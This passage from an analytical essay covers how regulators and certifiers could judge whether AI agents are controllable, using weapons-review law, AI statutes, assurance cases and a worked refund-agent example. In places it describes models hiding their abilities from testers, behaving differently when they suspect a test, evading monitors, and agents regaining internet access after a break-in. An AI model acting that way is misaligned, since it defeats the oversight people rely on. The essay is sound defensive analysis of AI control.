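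The directive requires officials to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it sets no failure rate and leaves them to decide what is acceptable. They must also decide what damage is "unacceptable" for operator-supervised weapons, which must let a person intervene before damage reaches that level. This second requirement resembles the earlier comparison between response time and time to harm, but without any numbers.

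The directive also has large exceptions. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons don't need the senior approvals, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive them for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. Congress has legislated on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that broke into an enemy's computers would not need approval under it, even though such an agent is more like the refund agent than a missile is.

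### The directive and the UN talks in 2026

These rules come from the 2023 version of the directive and may change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

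Congress may also put the review into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined. A draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June tries to define it in part. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Liang considers the bill's passage uncertain. The Pentagon had also proposed a two-thirds budget cut for the office that would enforce the bill's testing rules.

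International talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. In 2023, the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Any treaty would bind only the states that joined it. As of March 2026, international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

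Governments also disagree about how to describe the human's role. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. British military rules require "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles refer to appropriate levels of judgement and care. If a commander sets a weapon's area and time limits and then loses contact with it, it is easier to argue that the commander exercised appropriate judgement than that they still had meaningful control.

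### A precedent with hardly any published cases

Article 36 doesn't oblige a state to publish its reviews, and few states do. Only a limited number are known to carry them out systematically. The Pentagon is no more open about its own directive. In 2023, a spokesperson said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

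Secrecy may keep an enemy from learning how to defeat the weapon, but it greatly weakens the reviews as a precedent. Lawyers usually learn what a vague phrase means from decided cases. Outsiders can't see how many autonomous weapons the Pentagon's officials have refused, what failure rate they accepted, or how many tests persuaded them. An AI certifier can therefore borrow the questions in a weapons review, but has almost no published answers to compare its own with. The reviewers also work for the government that wants the weapon, and without published cases outsiders can't tell whether they are strict.

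### What AI rules require

The main AI rules differ in whether someone has to reach a finding about control, write a plan or only file a report.

| Rule | Required before use | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A finding that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system | Usually the company that provides it | Law, applying in stages |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A finding that risks, including loss of control, are acceptable, with a plan and a report | The developer | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
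| California's SB 53 | A published plan and a report | The developer | Law since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published plan and a report | The developer | Law, due to apply from January 2027 |
| NSPM-11 | Assurance that AI is designed to be steerable and controllable | The government agency adopting it | Binding on US national security agencies |
| White House accord | A plan, followed by minimum standards | The company | Voluntary |

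Article 14 of the AI Act applies to uses that the European Union classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or running critical infrastructure. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, spot faults and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

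This list covers observability and interruptibility better than most AI rules do, but it doesn't set a response time or a success rate. A provider could install a stop button and write a training course without testing whether anyone would press the button. Testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands even though they had a way to refuse them. For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own compliance. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't on the high-risk list, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it.

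The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Providers need to check which timetable applies to their system.

The code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer that signs the code has to set criteria for acceptable risk, judge its model against them with a safety margin, and go ahead only if the model passes. The developer also sends a report to the EU's AI Office. Like a weapons review, the code requires a yes-or-no decision before release, but the developer writes the criteria. The judgement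 is also mainly about the model, so it can't establish whether a retailer that later connects the model to a payment system can control the resulting system.

SB 53 does not set a minimum level of control that a model must meet before release. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's or user's control. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must follow their own framework and publish a report when they release a new model, but a developer that honestly described weak controls could still comply.

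New York came closer to requiring a finding. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with the governor dropped that ban and moved closer to California's approach, although it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that more recent state laws have mostly dealt with narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions.

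### Federal policy and the White House accord

NSPM-11 is unusual in defining both controllability and steerability. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability to shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to submit standard testing methods, which could eventually make these definitions measurable. The definition of controllability currently sets no deadline for corrective action, so an agency could meet it with a correction that comes too late.

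The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from losing a system in the middle of a battle, but a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw would have to persuade the government before switching the system off. As Chin and colleagues' definition implies, the rule gives the commander more control by giving the developer less. Liang reports that this question had already caused a dispute earlier in 2026, when the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

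For commercial models, the federal government relies on voluntary review. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). In a September coalition letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to publish the framework. Unless it is published, outsiders can't tell what would count as failing, which is also the case with weapons reviews.

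On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, SpaceX's AI company, signed the White House accord. They promised controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and staff with enough authority to keep the models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessment and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Duball reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

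The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the ones that the companies have now accepted:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for technical safety controls |
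| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee that checks compliance |

A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit. Each company sets its own standards, so it could choose a low minimum and meet it. The auditors have no date by which they must finish, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a model that its auditor had not yet examined. Outsiders can at least check whether companies meet the dates, whereas the September text gave them nothing to check.

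### A ban until there is consensus

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a much stricter proposal. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay in place until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that development would be done "safely and controllably". The statement's signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

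Like the ICRC's position on unpredictable weapons, the statement puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. It has no legal force, and it doesn't specify which scientists would count or how many would have to agree. Its standard is also expert agreement rather than evidence, and experts could agree because they had seen a convincing proof or because they shared a mistaken assumption.

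A more practical objection is that nobody could test a superintelligent system while building one was forbidden. The consensus would have to rest on theory and on tests of weaker systems, whose results might not carry over. A supporter could reply that this is a reason for caution, since a developer who can't show beforehand that a system will be controllable would be testing it on the public. That reply is strongest if a failure would be irreversible, and weaker for systems that developers could build and test in stages, with a reliable way to stop after each one.

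### What the rules leave undefined

SB 53 and the EU code both use the phrase "loss of control", but policymakers have no shared understanding of it, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). The playbook presents the three grades of loss of control proposed by Stix and colleagues, and recommends that rules state which grade they mean.

Whether OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Under SB 53, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so the break-in wouldn't qualify on that ground, though it might on another. It arguably fits the EU code's description, because the agents regained internet access after staff had rebuilt the server. On Apollo Research's scale, it would be only a deviation unless the damage amounted to a national emergency. Duball reports that OpenAI now faces a class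 action in California over the incident, so a court may decide who was responsible without deciding whether anyone should have judged the deployment uncontrollable beforehand.

American launch rules and the car industry's guidance give numerical thresholds, but the other rules don't specify how reliable control has to be. The AI Act requires "effective" oversight, the Pentagon requires "appropriate" judgement, and the EU code requires the developer to find the risk acceptable. A certifier could defend almost any threshold under these words. This flexibility has some value, because a refund agent and a missile shouldn't have to meet the same standard, but the rules don't explain how the standard should rise with the possible harm.

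These rules also give little detail on who must reassess a deployment when it changes. Directive 3000.09 is the clearest, requiring a new approval after a substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or surroundings. No rule described here would clearly require the retailer to reassess its refund agent after giving it a new tool or doubling the number of agents each overseer watches.

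## The evidence a certifier could demand

A rule that requires "effective" or "appropriate" control leaves the certifier to decide how much evidence is enough. For each property, the certifier needs a threshold, someone responsible for meeting it, and a plan for handling inconclusive evidence.

### Three verdicts

The certifier can reach one of three verdicts:

- Shown controllable within a stated envelope: the evidence supports every claim of control that the developer makes for those conditions.
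- Not shown controllable: the evidence neither supports the claims nor refutes them.
- Shown uncontrollable: the evidence refutes a claim that has to be true for the deployment to be acceptable.

The trial of 29 overseers could lead to any of these. If all 29 stop the refund agent, the result supports the retailer's claim that at least 90% of its overseers would. If seven or more fail, the result refutes the claim, because a workforce that good would produce that many failures only about 2% of the time. One to six failures would be inconclusive, and as in the driver trials, many good deployments will get this result.

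"Uncontrollable" therefore means that control falls short of a chosen threshold. An 85% success rate among overseers might be good enough for an agent that books meeting rooms. The certifier should set the threshold before the trial, or the retailer could pick one it has already met.

### Who has to prove what

If the evidence is inconclusive, the deployment has to wait when the burden of proof is on the developer and goes ahead when it is on the objector.

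In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but it can usually sell a dietary supplement without approval. The Food and Drug Administration must then show that the supplement is unsafe before removing it. The agency banned supplements containing the stimulant ephedra in 2004, after reports linked them to more than 100 deaths.

Placing the burden of proof on developers has a drawback too, since it keeps some good systems out of use. A certifier could divide the burden according to how reversible the harm is. The retailer might have to prove that losses from the refund agent have a firm limit, while a critic who objected to the tone of the agent's emails would have to show that they were worse than those written by staff.

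### Weighing benefit against loss

A simple decision rule avoids the question of who has to prove what. Let p be the probability that the deployment is uncontrollable, B the benefit if it is controllable, and L the loss if it isn't. On average, deploying is worth (1 − p)B − pL, and withholding is worth nothing. The certifier should therefore withhold approval when

p > B / (B + L)

If the refund agent would save the retailer £100,000 when controllable and cost it £900,000 when uncontrollable, the threshold is 10%. L has to be the average loss from an uncontrollable deployment, not the worst possible loss, because such a deployment may never go wrong.

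The rule leaves out the option of learning more first. If p is 5%, it recommends deploying, which is worth £50,000 on average. But a £10,000 trial that reliably revealed whether the agent was controllable would raise the average to £85,000, because the retailer would deploy only if the agent passed.

The rule becomes fragile when L is vast. With a benefit of £100,000 and a possible loss of £100 billion, the threshold for p is about one in a million. An expert who puts p at one in 100,000 would withhold approval, while one who puts it at one in 10 million would grant it, and no practical test could settle their disagreement. Anyone could also block a deployment by imagining a larger disaster, or justify one by imagining a larger benefit.

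A trial also doesn't supply p directly. The chance that a claim is false depends partly on how plausible it was before the trial, so a claim that passes at 95% confidence may have more or less than a 5% chance of being false. The formula also adds gains and losses as if they fell on the same people, although the retailer may collect the savings while its customers suffer the harm.

The retailer can often achieve more by reducing the possible loss, L, than by estimating its probability, p, more precisely. If a firm cap and a daily check limited the total loss to £100,000, the threshold would rise to 50%, and the experts would no longer need to agree on the exact probability.

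### Claims, arguments and defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Suppose the retailer claims that refunds can't exceed £20,000 a day. It argues that the payment software rejects any refund that would take the total over the cap, and that the agent has no other way to issue refunds. Its evidence is an inspection of the code, a test with simultaneous requests and a list of the agent's credentials.

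A reason to doubt any part of the case is called a defeater. Engineers distinguish three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when a bank statement shows £23,000 of refunds in one day.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as when the engineers tested an older version of the payment software.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim. For example, the cap may work perfectly but apply separately to each of ten copies of the agent.

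The developer has to answer each defeater or narrow the claim. John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute proposed measuring confidence by how many of the identified doubts the developer has eliminated. That measure can't include doubts nobody has thought of, so someone who didn't write the case should look for them.

Britain required safety cases (assurance cases about safety) for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case can give false comfort. In 2006, a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the hazard that probably caused the fire.

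UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products first published in 2020, contains several protections against this. It lists hazards and common mistakes for the safety case to address, and it requires an independent assessment. Companies also have to choose indicators that would show during operation if a claim was no longer true. For the refund agent, one indicator could be the number of payments the software rejects, since a sudden rise would suggest that the agent had started trying to exceed its limits. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety, so the company still has to justify its own.

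*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, is an early attempt to adapt the method to advanced AI. It considers a hypothetical agent that works inside an AI company and might leak confidential data. Testers build an adversarial version of the agent and measure how often it gets data past the safeguards. The case depends on three claims: the testers brought out the model's full ability to leak data, the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and the developers' estimate of the risk is cautious. The approach suits a certifier because it doesn't assume that the model is well behaved. But it has been sketched only for a hypothetical deployment, and a model that hid its ability from the testers would make the first claim false.

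Companies have also published arguments about real models. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that research automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material it used, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the updated review. In an assurance case, an outsider should look for weaknesses and the developer should respond, as happened here.

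### A table of demands

For a particular deployment, the certifier could ask for the following:

| Demand | Evidence | Possible threshold | Who produces it | What would defeat it | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | A list of permitted actions and limits, with tests of the software that enforces them | Software limits every action that could cause serious loss | Deployer | A route to the same harm that the list leaves out | Met |
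| Steerability | Results before and after the overseer changes an instruction, from many starting points | At most 2% of results break the new instruction | Deployer | Starting points unlike those in real use | Partly met |
| Overseer trial | Unannounced faults during ordinary shifts | All of 29 overseers stop the agent in time | Independent assessor | Staff who expected the fault, or a later increase in their workload | Met |
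| Time available | The measured response time for each kind of harm | The slowest response takes at most two-thirds of the time to harm | Deployer | A faster way to cause the same harm | Partly met |
| Stop function | Stop orders at random moments, then a search for later actions | Nothing gets through in 299 stops | Deployer, then an independent assessor | A working copy of the credentials, or a switch the agent can change | Met |
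| Monitoring | Planted violations of each kind, and the rate of false alarms | The monitor catches all of 29 of each kind | Deployer and model developer | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down | Partly met |
| Test coverage | Results of every trial, the conditions covered, and whether the model suspected a test | No serious failure in 2,995 independent trials, and no change in behaviour under suspicion | Independent assessor, using the developer's records | Signs that the model behaves differently in real work | Not met |

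"Met" means that a competent company could supply the evidence for a narrow agent with existing methods, not that companies usually do. Steerability is only partly met because someone has to judge whether each result follows the instruction. Response time is easy to measure, but some harms leave no time to respond. Monitors work well for violations that testers can plant, and less well for those that depend on a model's hidden reasoning. Test coverage is not met because nobody can yet reliably rule out that a model behaves differently when its situation looks like a test.

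The thresholds are examples, and a certifier should raise them as the possible harm grows. For instance, 299 clean stops support a reliability of 99%, but American launch rules require 99.9% for the most dangerous rockets.

### The refund agent's results

Suppose the retailer submits the refund agent at its limit of ten refunds a minute, and considers £10,000 the most it can afford to lose in one incident. The certifier receives these invented results:

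| Demand | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | The payment software enforced every limit, even with simultaneous requests | Shown |
| Steerability | After a change of policy, 9 of 300 decisions broke the new policy | Not shown |
| Overseer trial | All eight overseers stopped a planted fraud, the slowest in nine minutes | Not shown |
| Time available | The agent could pay out £10,000 in five minutes | Shown uncontrollable |
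| Stop function | Nothing got through in 299 stops | Shown |
| Monitoring | The monitor caught all 29 forged notices, but nobody tested it on misleading emails | Shown for notices only |
| Test coverage | No serious failure in 3,000 trials, but nobody checked whether the model suspected a test | Not shown |

More testing could settle some of these rows. Nine bad decisions in 300 could easily come from an agent whose true rate is below 2% or well above it. Eight successful overseers are too few to support the 90% claim.

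More testing would not give the overseer more time to act. The agent could pay out £18,000 in the nine minutes the overseer takes to respond, so the overseer can't keep the loss below £10,000. The retailer has to change the deployment. It could lower the daily cap to £10,000 or slow the agent to three refunds a minute.

A good result in one row can't make up for a failure in another, since a perfect stop switch doesn't help if nobody notices the fraud. But the retailer can narrow its claims. If it sends every refusal to staff and lets the agent email only fixed templates, it no longer has to show that a monitor catches misleading emails. The certifier could then certify a firm limit on losses without certifying that every refund is correct.

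### An agent with open internet access

All these demands become harder to meet if the agent can do any task on any website. This is especially true of the envelope, because a web browser is a single tool that can reach millions of payment pages, message boards and official forms. The deployer can't list every harmful use, and restricting the agent to a list of permitted sites would end its open access.

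Without an envelope, the time available to intervene is unknown, because some actions on outside sites do harm at once. If 29 overseers catch one kind of fault, that doesn't show they would catch an unrelated one. Testers don't know which tasks users will set, so they can't say what a clean record covers. The stop function is least affected, since the deployer can still revoke its own credentials and cut the connection. But the agent may already have opened accounts elsewhere or scheduled work on someone else's computer.

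Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no standard approach for a "generic" vehicle. Certifying particular uses would also suit a general agent. A certifier could approve it for reading public pages through a connection that blocks submissions, then consider each additional use separately. If the certifier approved every use at once, it would have to rely mainly on trust in the model.

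### Reliability profiles for financial agents

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, work out a similar scheme in detail. Hsu was formerly the acting head of the agency that supervises America's national banks. The September working draft proposes that each deployed agent have a profile, a signed document that makes a claim someone could prove false. They write the scope of the claim for a deployment D as

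S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the agent's level of autonomy, O is its operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. The profile adds the evidence, the minimum results the agent must achieve, the conditions under which the claim expires, and the issuer's identity.

Autonomy runs from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval and software blocks anything outside its limits. At T2, a person approves every material action. The level depends on what people actually do, so a company couldn't claim close supervision just because its software has an "approve" button. If the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, in which the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure. A bank could check its reviewers by occasionally planting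 a wrong but harmless proposal.

The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to reverse. Reading is the least serious, moving money is irreversible, and creating more agents can multiply the risk. The draft also lists 55 controls, from spending caps to a tested kill switch.

A profile can have three levels of assurance:

| Level | What happens | What the institution can claim |
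|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | Software compiles the institution's documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent | "This is what we believe we have deployed" |
| 2, validated | The institution tests the agent in its own environment | The agent had no critical control failure under the tested conditions |
| 3, verified | A qualified outsider runs the tests | The same, with independent evidence |

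Each of the four parts of the scope gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. Permitted and prohibited actions count as one part. If independent tests cover everything except an agent's controls, which the institution has only described, the agent's overall level is 1. This prevents a company from advertising its strongest evidence and hiding its weakest. The profile also records where each statement came from. If an agent can only read data according to a policy document, but its credentials also let it write, the profile shows the conflict.

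The scheme has no full example of an agent like the refund agent. Hsu and colleagues give two full examples, an agent that writes code and one that investigates possible financial crime. Both work at T2, and neither may move money or contact customers. The refund agent does both without approval, so it would probably be at T4, where the evidence has to come from software limits and a tested fallback state.

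The minimum results also lack numbers. The coding agent must make no "attempted catastrophic action during the run", but a clean record is much stronger evidence after 3,000 runs than after ten. Hsu and colleagues leave open how often to repeat a test, and how to keep shared tests trustworthy when agents can recognise them. Nobody has yet tried the profiles at real institutions, so it isn't known whether two banks would describe the same agent the same way, or whether a good profile predicts fewer incidents.

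### Who may look

The retailer can produce most of the evidence about its own tools and staff. Only the developer can provide evidence about how the model was trained and how it behaved inside the developer's own company, and that evidence can be essential. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

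Developers have recently given outside evaluators more access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessors have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company wants evaluators to examine it and publish their reasoned conclusions.

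The next month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list most of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing material but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

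A certifier who relies on such a report has an expert's word for the claim, but can't check the evidence or look for defeaters in it. That is still much better than relying on the developer's word alone. One remedy would be to let a second assessor, chosen by a regulator, read the unredacted report.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, whose terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have done so during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

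According to an announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

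Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out narrower terms. Transluce staff will have six weeks to study OpenAI's own alignment tests. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about that model. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce takes no payment and acknowledges that its access is not "employee-like".

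OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a particular weakness for a certifier, since a company may use those models for months before customers see them.

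Outside assessors also have few common rules. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Some groups have started to write rules. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* follows AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, which would make their reports easier to use in an assurance case. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI asks in its principles for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay can protect users from a flaw others might exploit, but a certifier who decides during the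 delay needs to know the flaw exists.

These assessors study models and the companies that build them, not the retailer's deployment. They could tell a certifier whether a model tends to evade monitoring, but not whether the retailer's payment software has a cap. A certifier needs both kinds of evidence, and no single assessor provides both.

### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate covers the deployment that the certifier examined, so any change that could make its evidence out of date should suspend it. The retailer doesn't have to repeat every test each time:

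| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New model version | Steerability, overseer trial, monitoring, test coverage |
| New tool, such as gift codes | Envelope, time available, stop function, monitoring, test coverage |
| Wider permission, such as a higher refund limit | Envelope, time available, test coverage |
| More agents for each overseer | Overseer trial, time available |
| Incident | Whatever the incident contradicts, and anything that depends on it |

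The retailer should choose a service that lets it stay on one model version. If the developer can update the model without notice, the certificate could become invalid without the retailer knowing.

An incident should count even if it causes no loss. If the agent tries to pay £2,000 and the software blocks it, the cap has worked, but the attempt contradicts a claim that the agent respects its instructions. An incident at another company that uses the same model may matter too, so certificates should require developers to report such incidents to their customers.

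Certificates should also expire after a fixed time, because the surroundings can change even if the deployment doesn't. Hsu and colleagues use a validity of one month in both their examples, or less if something material changes. They suggest that a profile could lapse automatically unless someone renews it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined agents used inside four AI companies, also states the four-week period its assessment covers.

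Renewing a certificate every month is demanding for a small deployment. The refund agent needs ten days to complete 2,995 trials, so the retailer would spend a third of each month collecting evidence for the next certificate. Monitoring live work could provide some of that evidence, as long as staff check a sample of the work for failures the monitor misses.

The retailer also needs to know what to do when a certificate lapses. Its staff can't keep up with the complaints alone, so it may be tempted to keep quiet about an incident to avoid a shutdown. The certifier could reduce that temptation by agreeing in advance to a restricted mode, in which the agent drafts each refund and a person issues it.

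## Where the comparison with engineered machines fails

Most of the evidence a certifier could demand comes from methods designed for rockets, cars and reactors. Those methods may not suit AI agents, which differ from such machines in several ways. Some of the differences matter less than they seem to, and others make agents easier to test.

### No checker works for every program

Certifiers can't have a program that will tell them, from the code of any AI system they give it, whether the system will ever do harm. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result, proving that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program computes rather than how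 its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Computer scientists call questions about such properties undecidable. A checker can measure the length of any program, because length isn't semantic. But Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that Rice's theorem covers whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set.

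Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI far more intelligent than people. Their proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a checker exists that always finishes and correctly reports whether program R harms people when it runs on input D.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program, HaltHarm. It runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, runs a routine that harms people.
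3. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops.
4. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

A control system that lets a program run if and only if it is harmless would need this checker. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligent AI by assuming that it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They accept that approximate checkers may work, with a small but nonzero error rate. They note that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, but they doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

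The main reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER observes that the theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but engineers need to know about a particular one. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. Likewise, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

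The reply depends heavily on that last point. Suppose the refund agent can write and run code. It is still one particular program, but whether it does harm now depends on the code a customer's message might lead it to run. With unlimited time and memory, the proof would apply again. An earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo et al., 2024) describes a similar problem with loops. A language model that produces a limited amount of text always stops, but an agent that keeps calling the model might not. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable again.

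A decidable question can still be impractical to answer. If a complaint has 1,000 characters of 8 bits each, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible complaints, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, and nobody could test them all. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any that fails with one known to be acceptable. The refund agent's payment software already works this way, so it doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

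Alfonseca and colleagues proved that a perfect control system, which must allow everything harmless, is impossible. A certifier doesn't need one, and can instead reject whatever nobody can verify, accepting that this will exclude some safe systems. This works for payments, but not for a rule against misleading emails, because nobody can write an exact test of what is misleading. That difficulty would remain even if every question about programs were decidable.

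Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the use of Rice's theorem here. A machine might write a secret in its memory and erase it before giving an innocent answer, so anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. Containment would then depend on how the machine computes as well as on its output, and Rice's theorem wouldn't apply. Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable, which is easy to show when the secret is a single forbidden symbol. If HaltHarm runs T using only other symbols, then writes the forbidden one instead of harming people, a checker for leaks could again determine whether T stops. Fox's correction therefore doesn't give the certifier a general checker.

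*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a similar argument, using Turing's result and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to conclude that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is true, unpredictable behaviour can be bounded. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can set a maximum bet and so knows the most it can lose on a spin.

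### Yampolskiy's wider case

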